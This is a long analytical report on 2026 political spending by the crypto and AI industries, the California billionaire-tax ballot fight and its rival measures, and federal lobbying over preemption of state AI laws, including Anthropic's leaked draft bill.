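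The small payments are much more common. White classified the 171 contests in which crypto and AI groups spent money in 2026, using the Cook Political Report's ratings for general elections and polls for primaries. The outcome was never in doubt in 105 of them (61%). Those races received 18% of the money, while the 44 competitive ones received 72%. Crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats. A candidate who is certain to win does not need that money, and White interprets the payments as a way to reward loyalty and improve the groups' win record.

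The adverts seldom mention the industry that funds them. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 showing an advert that promoted Chris Gober to Republican primary voters as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The advert did not explicitly mention AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Semafor's *The year tech started losing* notes that crypto-funded adverts also make no attempt to persuade voters that crypto matters. The groups probably avoid these subjects because an advert about immigration is likely to win more votes than one about AI regulation, and the candidate will know who paid for it either way. In a March poll by NBC News, 57% of voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and in a survey by Blue Rose Research AI ranked 29th among 39 issues.

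The Gober advert never mentioned that its sponsors wanted something from Congress. To learn this, a voter would need to look up American Mission, and then Leading the Future. The super PACs do report their donors, and there is a reasonable defence of their approach. Campaigns of every kind choose the message that works, and a company facing new laws has an obvious interest in who passes them.

### New York's 12th district

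The AI groups spent more on a Democratic primary in Manhattan than on any other race. Jerry Nadler was retiring from a seat so safely Democratic that the primary would in practice choose his successor. Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman who once worked for the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish information on their safeguards and report safety incidents.

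Leading the Future made Bores its main target and spent more than $8.1 million against him. One of its early adverts did discuss AI, arguing that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. You Can Push Back, a super PAC created by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, added nearly $2 million. Sledge puts the combined spending of Leading the Future and Public First at $21.3 million, while Rogelberg counts $27 million from all AI groups, including $19 million for Bores. On any of these counts, the groups supporting Bores spent far more than those opposing him.

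On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who took 39% of the vote. Bores finished a few thousand votes behind, and Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, was a distant third.

Leading the Future spent money attacking Bores and he lost, but the group's leaders did not say the attack had worked. Asked about the result for Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who want a national framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued that the attack had helped Bores. He said Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash then brought him close to winning.

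Calvin's account fits the timing, but it leaves out the $15 million or more that friendly groups spent on Bores over the same months. Either the backlash or this spending could have raised his standing, and the polls do not show which did. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, as he was the favourite and had $10 million in backing from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The result is compatible with the attack adverts losing Bores the seat, having no effect, or gaining him votes.

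Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future therefore helped to defeat the candidate Public First had funded, but the winner held similar views and also supported AI regulation.

### The November results

After New York, the AI groups became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

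Among competitive races, the network spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Stan reports that two of the network's super PACs spent $4.8 million on her. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports nearly $4.1 million in AI money for Graham, including spending in her primary runoff. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, who called her opponent "Data Center Darline", won the election.

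Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but its own record was mixed. It had spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost, but also $960,000 in the primary to help Rhett Marques, a Republican who then lost in Alabama. Bores, the candidate it spent the most on, had lost in June. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost, probably more because it was a bad year for their party than because of anyone's position on AI.

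The crypto groups lost more because they had spent more. In Ohio, Brown ran for the seat JD Vance had left to become vice president. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent over $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $24 million opposing Brown. That made it the industry's most expensive race ever. Brown won decisively, though he had lost his previous Ohio race when crypto groups spent $40 million against him. His opponent had changed since then and, above all, so had the national mood. His win despite the higher spending makes it harder to credit crypto money with his earlier defeat.

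Fairshake's main success in a close general election was in Nebraska, where it spent about $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent. The Republican senator Pete Ricketts, a member of the Banking Committee, kept his seat. Osborn had also spoken positively about crypto, so Fairshake was rewarding Ricketts as a reliable ally, not punishing an opponent of the industry.

### Why a 92% success rate means little

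After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Combined success rate: (74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 84 ÷ 92 = 91%

Competitive races only: 10 ÷ 18 = 56%

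If Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, its success rate would still have been 80% (74 of 92). Backing another 74 certain winners at $150,000 each would have raised the rate to 95% without changing its influence on any close election. Such a rate mainly measures how many safe seats a group chooses to spend on. Fairshake's 10 wins in the 18 competitive races are about what a group would get by picking sides at random.

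White found that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had backed candidates who lost. Of the total, $58.6 million went to the races of three House and Senate Republicans who lost in November: Husted, Bill Huizenga in Michigan and Bryan Steil in Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. Another $14.9 million went to three failed attempts to stop Democrats in primaries, the largest of them $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate race. These six defeats account for $73.5 million, or 48% of Fairshake's spending.

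Several other counts appeared in the days after the election, and they differ mainly in which races they include.

| Count | Won | Races included |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's spokesman | 86 of 93 | The whole cycle |
| White, whole cycle | 84 of 92 | The same network, split into favourites and competitive races |
| Lang and Price | 29 of 34 | Fairshake's November races, with several still uncalled |
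| White, November | 1 of 4 | Fairshake's competitive general elections |

*Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) is a Reuters report written the morning after the vote. Fairshake was involved in only about 34 races that November, so the totals of 92 and 93 must be mostly primaries. White's total is one race and two wins lower than the spokesman's, perhaps because of a late result or a different way of treating a candidate who withdrew, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

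One weakness of White's division into favourites and competitive races is that early money can help make a candidate the favourite. A race may look safe in polls partly because a super PAC had already paid for adverts. This matters most in primaries, where campaigning seems to have more effect and where the industry did better. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. By subtraction from White's totals, Fairshake won about nine of fourteen competitive primaries but only one of four competitive general elections.

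### The industry's reply

Fairshake's spokesman, Geoff Vetter, pointed to Nebraska, where he said the network had been the biggest spender and had helped Ricketts through a difficult campaign. The industry also cites its longer record. In 2024 it helped elect dozens of sympathetic members of Congress, who later helped pass a law on stablecoins, crypto tokens that hold a fixed value against the dollar. Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, said shortly before the results that crypto's position compared with two years earlier was "night and day".

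This is a stronger argument than the 92% win rate, because a company that wants a law should care more about whether Congress passes it than about how many of its super PAC's candidates win. But the industry also had a president who favoured it and Republican majorities in both houses, so the stablecoin law is weak evidence of what the donations achieved.

### Does the money work even when it loses?

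Kovacevich told Rogelberg that these groups are partly trying to send a signal to other politicians. White made the same point before the vote in the Bores race, saying that one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but the winning side could use the result to threaten others. If so, the number of races won doesn't reflect much of what donors are paying for.

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, by the economists Chamon and Kaplan, models an interest group whose donations depend on what a candidate and her opponent each promise. The group offers the candidate a small donation if she supports its bill and threatens to give her opponent a large one if she opposes it. If she supports the bill, the group makes only the small donation, so the visible donations are a fraction of the money that influenced her. The model predicts that groups with narrow interests will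 mainly fund candidates who are going to win easily, and Chamon and Kaplan report that the data show this.

Fairshake's $150,000 payments to safe candidates fit the prediction, as does its habit of advertising its reserves. Early in the cycle, by White's count, crypto super PACs had $221 million and had spent $3 million. In January 2026, when a Senate committee was about to vote on the Clarity Act, the industry's main bill on crypto regulation, Fairshake announced that it had $193 million (Fortune, 2026).

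The bill's progress is the best available test of the threat, and the results are discouraging for the industry. Democrats on that committee did not support the bill, despite the announcement. In May two Democrats on the Banking Committee, Angela Alsobrooks and Ruben Gallego, voted to send it to the full Senate. Crypto groups had spent about $10 million helping Gallego win in 2024. But both senators then said they would not support the bill on the floor without an ethics rule, according to NOTUS's *Senate Punts Crypto Bill, But Regulation Fight Likely Before Midterms*, because Democrats objected to the money Trump was making from crypto. In September the Senate voted against advancing it. That vote came before Brown's victory, when Fairshake's record in Ohio was still frightening and most members had an election coming.

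The industry could answer that it had already won much of the argument. Alsobrooks said the country needed the regulation, and she and Gallego, both Democrats, were negotiating over the president's business interests rather than rejecting the bill. The 2024 campaign against Brown may have pushed them that far, or they may simply have agreed with the bill.

Wider evidence suggests, but does not prove, that outside spending influences votes. Balles, Matter and Stutzer compared independent expenditures with House votes on more than 1,100 bills between 2005 and 2018. Members' votes were systematically associated with outside spending by groups that had taken a position on the bill. But groups also spend money on members who already agree with them, which would produce the same pattern. And no study of spending can directly observe a threat that worked, because the group then never spends the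 money.

The threat of super PAC spending does not seem to have silenced many people on AI. Lasher won while promising regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, denounced AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and advanced from the primary on the same day as Lasher. Candidates who decided not to mention AI after watching the attack on Bores would be harder to find, because they would leave no record of the decision.

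Taking the money can now also hurt a candidate. The American Prospect (2026) reports that Senate Democrats circulated a poll in which 84% of Democratic primary voters viewed crypto-backed candidates unfavourably. A party poll on such a question deserves some suspicion, but several progressive candidates did win primaries after attacking opponents over their crypto ties. This kind of threat probably works best on issues that voters ignore, because members lose nothing by giving in. Giving in becomes riskier as crypto and AI become more unpopular.

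Brown's return to the Senate weakens, but does not remove, the warning that Fairshake spent $40 million to send in 2024. Most members of Congress facing a $64 million campaign could not count on a year as favourable to their party as 2026 was for Democrats, and even a candidate who survives one has to raise the money to answer it. By Grigera Naón's figures, the crypto groups may have as much as $90 million left. Leading the Future has just over $20 million. Vetter told Reuters that members of the new Congress "will have a choice" of whether to protect consumers and American jobs or "fight progress".

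## California's 2026 vote on a billionaire tax

On the day that Musk and the crypto industry lost the Senate races on which they had spent the most, another group of technology billionaires won two of the three ballot measure campaigns they had paid for in California. Anyone who gathers enough signatures there can put a proposed law or constitutional amendment, called a proposition, on the ballot, and it takes effect if a majority votes for it. Voters rejected Proposition 40, which would have taxed the fortunes of the state's billionaires. They also passed Proposition 42, which billionaires had funded to stop that tax and which now bars the state from imposing a similar one.

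### A one-time tax of 5%

The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West proposed Proposition 40 because it estimated that California would lose $100 billion in federal healthcare funding over five years, and it wanted billionaires to replace the money. Anyone worth $1 billion or more who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 would have paid 5% of their net worth. The tax generally excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026). Ninety percent of the revenue was reserved for health care, and the rest for education, food assistance and administering the tax.

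The full text, printed in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, set a tax rate that rose with wealth. Someone worth $1.05 billion would have paid 2.5%, and anyone worth $1.1 billion or more would have paid 5% of their entire fortune. Taxpayers could have spread the payments over five years, with an annual charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance.

The Tax Foundation argued that some founders might have owed much more than 5%, according to InvestmentNews' *California's billionaire tax would cost more than 5%, warns think tank* (2026). One reason was a rule presuming that a founder's share of a private company was at least as large as their share of its votes. If the state valued a company at $20 billion and its founder had 10% of the shares but 40% of the votes, the founder would owe tax on $8 billion, even though the shares were worth $2 billion. The tax would be $400 million,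 or 20% of the shares' value. The founder could submit a certified appraisal instead, but only with clear and convincing evidence that the presumption was wrong.

### How much it would have raised

The union said the tax would raise $100 billion. That is 5% of $2 trillion, which the measure's text gives as the combined wealth of about 200 California billionaires, so the estimate left little room for tax avoidance or a fall in share prices. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, expected "tens of billions" over several years. It also expected some billionaires to leave or rearrange their affairs, which would probably cost the state less than $1 billion a year in income tax.

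Economists at the conservative Hoover Institution were much gloomier. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* puts the revenue at $40 billion but expects a net loss of at least $25 billion once the lost income tax is counted. So the lost income tax must be worth at least $65 billion in today's money. At an interest rate of 3%, that takes a permanent loss of about $2 billion a year:

$65 billion × 0.03 = $1.95 billion a year

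If the state instead lost $1 billion a year forever, the most that the Legislative Analyst's Office thought likely, the total loss would be worth about $33 billion today, and the tax would still raise slightly more than that, even using Hoover's revenue figure. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many billionaires would leave the state.

Neither side has good evidence on whether the tax would make billionaires leave. It would have applied to people who lived in California ten months before the vote, so nobody could escape it by moving after the result. But people had a few weeks to move after the proposal became public in late 2025, and others might have left for fear of a second "one-time" tax. Brin and Larry Page were cutting ties with the state by January, and Brin now lists a Nevada address (Wallace 2026, *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax*).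 Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years and arranged a share deal with Meta so that he could pay the tax without losing his stake, but some shareholders have sued to block the deal (Stanciuc 2026, *California rejects billionaire tax after Brin spends $102m to stop it*).

The most confident forecasts also came from people who had taken a side on the tax. The California Budget & Policy Center points out that the economist Emmanuel Saez helped write both Proposition 40 and the study behind the union's figure.

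### Two rival measures

In January 2026 Brin set up a committee called Building a Better California. By April it had put $77.75 million into six possible ballot measures, according to IVN's *Billionaires, Voter ID, Uber, and More*. Two of the measures, neither of which mentioned billionaires, gathered enough signatures.

Proposition 41 required audits of programmes funded by new special taxes. It also banned any new state tax whose revenue did not count towards a spending limit that voters approved in 1979. Proposition 40 exempted its own revenue from that limit.

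Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on owning personal property, which covers almost everything except real estate, including shares, business stakes and retirement accounts. It also banned most retroactive taxes, including those based on where somebody lived before the tax took effect, according to the copy of the text in GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*. Proposition 40 broke both bans because it taxed the ownership of shares based on where people had lived the previous January.

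Either measure could have cancelled the billionaire tax even if a majority had voted for it:

1. Each one had a clause listing the features that would put another measure on the same ballot in conflict with it. For Proposition 41 this was a tax outside the spending limit, and for Proposition 42 a tax on owning assets or a retroactive tax.
2. If Proposition 40 and the rival both won majorities, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail.
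3. If that was the rival, all of Proposition 40 would be void, including the parts that did not clash with anything.

So the tax could have won 52% of the vote and still failed because Proposition 42 won 55%. This looked possible in September, when LAist's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026) reported that 52% of likely voters supported the tax and that voters were also backing both rival measures. The clauses might not have worked, since they did not name Proposition 40, and the state's official guide, the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 42*, said only that courts "could find" a conflict.

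Proposition 40 had a similar clause, which would have voided competing measures on taxing billionaires' net worth if they won fewer votes. But its supporters needed both a majority and more votes than each rival measure, so its opponents only had to prevent one of the two.

Rival ballot measures are an old tactic in California. In 1978 the legislature put its own property-tax relief on the ballot beside the much stricter Proposition 13, and voters chose Proposition 13 (CalMatters, *California voters will decide 14 ballot measures, billionaire tax included*, 2026). In 2026, unusually, the people who would have owed the tax paid for the alternatives. Before the campaign began, these countermeasures had forced the union to spend most of its available funds on gathering signatures, according to Kiernan's *Wall Street Journal* report *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (2026).

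### The money

No law capped what Brin could give. The Supreme Court struck down a $250 cap on contributions to ballot-measure committees in *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley* (1981) because a ballot measure has no candidate for donors to corrupt.

Opponents of the tax contributed $378.4 million, including money for the rival measures, which was about 11 times the $33.5 million from its supporters (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). Building a Better California raised more than $333 million of the opponents' money, including $102 million from Brin. The venture capitalist John Doerr and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, also gave.

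Spending against the tax made far more financial sense for a billionaire than spending on a Senate race. Brin has more than $200 billion, so he would have owed over $10 billion if the state had counted him as a resident on the tax date. His $102 million is about 1% of that, so it was worth spending if it cut his chance of having to pay by even one percentage point. Musk could not make the same calculation for Ken Paxton's Senate race, because nobody knows the dollar value of a friendly senator.

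| Measure | What the billionaires' committee wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40, the tax | No | Rejected, 52.8% to 47.2% |
| Proposition 41, audits and spending limit | Yes | Rejected |
| Proposition 42, ban on wealth taxes | Yes | Passed, about 51.3% to 48.7% |

The Associated Press called the vote in favor of Proposition 42 on 13 November, when "yes" led by 2.6 points with an estimated 96% of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). California certifies its results in December, so the final margin may differ a little, but the outcome is very unlikely to change because "no" would need about 81% of the remaining votes.

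### Did the spending decide it?

The measure began with a clear lead in the polls but lost it in the autumn. The March figures below come from Nixon (2026), *California’s Proposed Billionaire Tax Gains Majority Support in New Poll*, the August ones from NBC Palm Springs (2026), and the other two from Main Street Independent's *PPIC poll shows 52% of likely voters opposing Proposition 40* (2026).

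| Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| March, registered voters | 52% | 33% |
| August, voters | 48% | 41% |
| Early September, likely voters | 52% | 46% |
| Mid-October, likely voters | 46% | 52% |
| Election result | 47.2% | 52.8% |

Support fell by only about five points from March to November, while opposition rose by twenty. The polls surveyed different groups of people, so small changes between them mean little, but most of the new opposition seems to have come from people who had been undecided. Adverts have the best chance of persuading these voters.

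The adverts, texts and mailers told voters that the tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts. Proposition 40 covered only billionaires, and it applied to their retirement savings only in Roth and similar accounts worth more than $10 million. The campaign for Proposition 42 made the same appeal, with firefighters' and police groups as its public face. One of these groups, the Peace Officers Research Association of California, gave $150,000. Billionaires gave $159 million, about a thousand times as much, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*.

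Voters also had reasons to reject the tax that were unrelated to Brin. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed it from the start and tried to negotiate it off the ballot. He argued that a tax in one state would push rich people into others, and said he would support a national one. The California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood argued that one-time money would not fix the state's finances (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). The teachers may also have objected because Proposition 40 exempted its revenue from the rule that guarantees schools a share of state money. The state Democratic Party backed the tax, but San Francisco's Democrats voted 17–4 against it.

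Newsom has influenced such votes before. In 2022 he campaigned against Proposition 30, another tax on the richest Californians. KQED reported that support for it dropped, and voters rejected it. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the 2026 result as part of voters' longer habit of rejecting or limiting taxes.

Voters aged 65 and over rejected Proposition 40 by roughly seven to three, while most of those under 30 supported it, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). The retirement adverts may not explain this divide, because a poll by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) had already found a divide by age in May, when 54% of likely voters still supported the tax.

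Proposition 41 is the best evidence that the money had limited influence. It failed even though the same donors paid for it and its official argument was about audits and waste. Heavy spending also failed in 2022, when casinos, tribes and betting companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on two rival measures to expand gambling and both lost. KQED reported before that vote that people who had seen the television adverts were more hostile than people who had not.

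### Research on ballot measures

Political scientists used to think that money could block a ballot measure but rarely pass one. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) found that business groups had little success using ballot measures to pass new laws and more success defending existing ones. In *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser argued that this pattern was partly misleading, because supporters spend the most when their measure is in trouble, which makes their money appear to achieve nothing. After correcting for this in California initiatives from 1976 to 2004, they found that spending by either side had strong effects.

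For a 2015 paper, Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton randomly chose which Oregon precincts would receive an advocacy group's mailed guide to the 2008 ballot measures. The guide increased support for some measures and reduced it for others.

This contrasts with the near-zero effect that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact in general elections between candidates. The difference is probably because ballot measures have no party label. Californians who knew nothing about Proposition 42 had only its title, endorsements and adverts to go on, whereas even Texans who knew nothing else about Paxton knew that he was a Republican. Without a label, a governor's endorsement also matters more, so the same research gives some support to both explanations of the 2026 result.

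Proposition 40 would have passed if 2.8% of voters had switched sides. On this evidence, an 11-to-1 spending advantage could plausibly have moved that many, but so could Newsom, who endorsed Proposition 42 in October, while the adverts were running. The case that money decided the outcome is stronger for Proposition 42, which had a narrower margin and probably would not have been on the ballot without donors who wanted to defeat the tax.

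Supporters of the tax responded that "buying an election is not the same as winning the debate". Their best argument is that about 200 people stood to lose $100 billion, so each had a strong reason to spend millions, while nearly 15 million people on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for the poor, each had a small stake and little money to campaign with. The billionaires can fairly answer that 200 people have too few votes to defeat a tax that falls only on them, so their only political defence is to persuade the majority, and that voters made the final decision in a secret ballot.

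### What Proposition 42 leaves behind

Proposition 40 would have taxed billionaires once, while Proposition 42 is part of the state constitution and has no end date. Yu and colleagues point out that it also prevents the many Democratic leaders who said they wanted the rich to pay more, but disliked how Proposition 40 was written, from passing a better-drafted tax on assets. Newsom can still argue for a national tax, which a state constitution cannot prevent.

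The ban does not affect income tax, property tax on real estate, or existing charges such as the vehicle licence fee. Critics told Wallace that it could reach capital gains. This seems doubtful for gains from a sale, since the text forbids taxes on "ownership or control", but the ban would probably prohibit a new tax on gains that people have not yet cashed in. The Legislative Analyst's Office says the ban could reduce future revenue but does not say by how much.

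The ban's supporters promised it would be permanent, but voters can repeal a constitutional amendment by a simple majority. The union plans to try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find another way to pay for health care. It would then have to persuade Californians to lift the ban as well as pass the tax, and the people who would owe the tax have already shown how much they will spend to oppose it.

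## Lobbying over state AI laws

AI companies that object to state laws want preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. They have to persuade Congress and the White House, because the United States has no national ballot measures like those Sergey Brin and his allies could put to California voters in response to the state's wealth tax. President Trump supported the companies, but by early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a preemption law.

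The states acted first because Congress had passed no general law on AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required businesses that use AI in decisions about hiring, lending, housing or health care to check the AI every year for discrimination. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing serious risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements.

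### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Budget bills attract lobbyists because the Senate can pass them by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. But the Byrd Rule bars from these bills any provisions that mainly concern policy rather than money.

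Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got round the rule by making the ban a condition of funding. States that wanted more money from the federal broadband programme would have to pause their AI laws. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, accepted this, according to *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, a post by lawyers at Covington on Inside Privacy. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said Cruz was holding $42 billion of broadband money hostage.

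Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states objected to the ban on state AI laws. Cantwell's account, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, also lists the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared the ban would block state laws on children's safety, agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt some laws. She then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the budget bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

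That vote makes preemption look less likely to pass than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove his own clause. With 47 seats, the Democrats needed only four Republicans to remove it, and once Blackburn had changed sides, the other Republicans had nothing to gain by voting to keep it.

### The defence bill and the executive order

The industry's allies tried again in November to block state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump campaign fundraiser who had become the White House adviser on AI and crypto, led the effort with Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Members of the defence committees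 in both chambers resisted. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure.

Nine days later Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and deny the states on that list any broadband money left over after the networks are built. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump's advisers had to write a bill for Congress, which could not override state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI.

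The order cannot cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote at the time that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can preempt a state law, and the courts decide disputes about it. The task force can still argue in court that a particular law is unconstitutional. One argument in the order is that states are regulating commerce beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made that harder to argue in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers in other states raise almost all of those pigs. A free-speech challenge to compulsory disclosure may have a better chance. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law on social media reporting, in a case brought by Musk's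 X.

By late November 2026 no court had endorsed the administration's case for preemption, but the pressure may already have worked in Colorado. Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

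### Congress in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a three-page framework of recommendations to Congress on AI law. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, penalising developers for what other people do with their models, or placing undue burdens on using AI for anything that would be legal without it. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and child abuse, and decide where data centres go. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, judged that a law written exactly to this plan would be highly favourable to the industry. The framework also opposed creating any new federal body to regulate AI. However, it left the courts to decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted work, which was a risk for the companies.

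Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a different bargain in June. Their draft bill would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After seven weeks of comments, they introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. In exchange, states could not add new obligations for developers on those three subjects. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

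In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a separate bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who considered it the only one with a chance before 2027. Less than a week later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone. The three senators were close to a deal until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report that relied on unnamed sources and was relayed by Newsquawk (2026). If the report is accurate, one company was able to delay a bill that the Senate majority leader supported.

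### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating to congressional offices.

Under the draft, the government could block an AI model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm had to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department, check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The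 companies they checked could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it weaker. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the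 wording.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. His team therefore put them into legislative language for a small number of offices, he said, but did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a text offered as a starting point shows what its sponsor would settle for. On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

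The two bills were similar on preemption, since both covered disclosure, audits and incident reports. They differed mainly in the federal rules that would replace the state ones. Requiring a court's approval to block a model can reasonably be defended, because it stops an administration from suspending the products of a company it dislikes, and Anthropic was in a dispute with this administration. But that argument does not justify letting the evaluators work without a licence.

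### What lobbyists do, and what it costs

Companies must report their federal lobbying costs to Congress every quarter. Their filings add up to these totals:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | about $3.1 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | about $26.3 million |

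Amazon, Google and Microsoft each report spending roughly $10 million to $20 million a year on federal lobbying. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and most of Meta's spending has little to do with state AI laws. The totals exclude lobbying in state capitals, advertising and grants to think tanks. Companies list the bills and agencies in their filings, but they don't have to disclose which members of Congress their lobbyists met or what the lobbyists asked for.

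The sums spent on lobbying are small compared with election spending. The $25 million that OpenAI's president and his wife gave to a super PAC was about eight times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

The most useful service lobbyists provide is writing the text of legislation, as with the Anthropic draft. A congressional office that wants to regulate AI audits needs definitions, thresholds and deadlines, and an outside draft supplies all three. Lobbyists also explain the technology, count votes and find witnesses. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them get more done, without changing anyone's mind.

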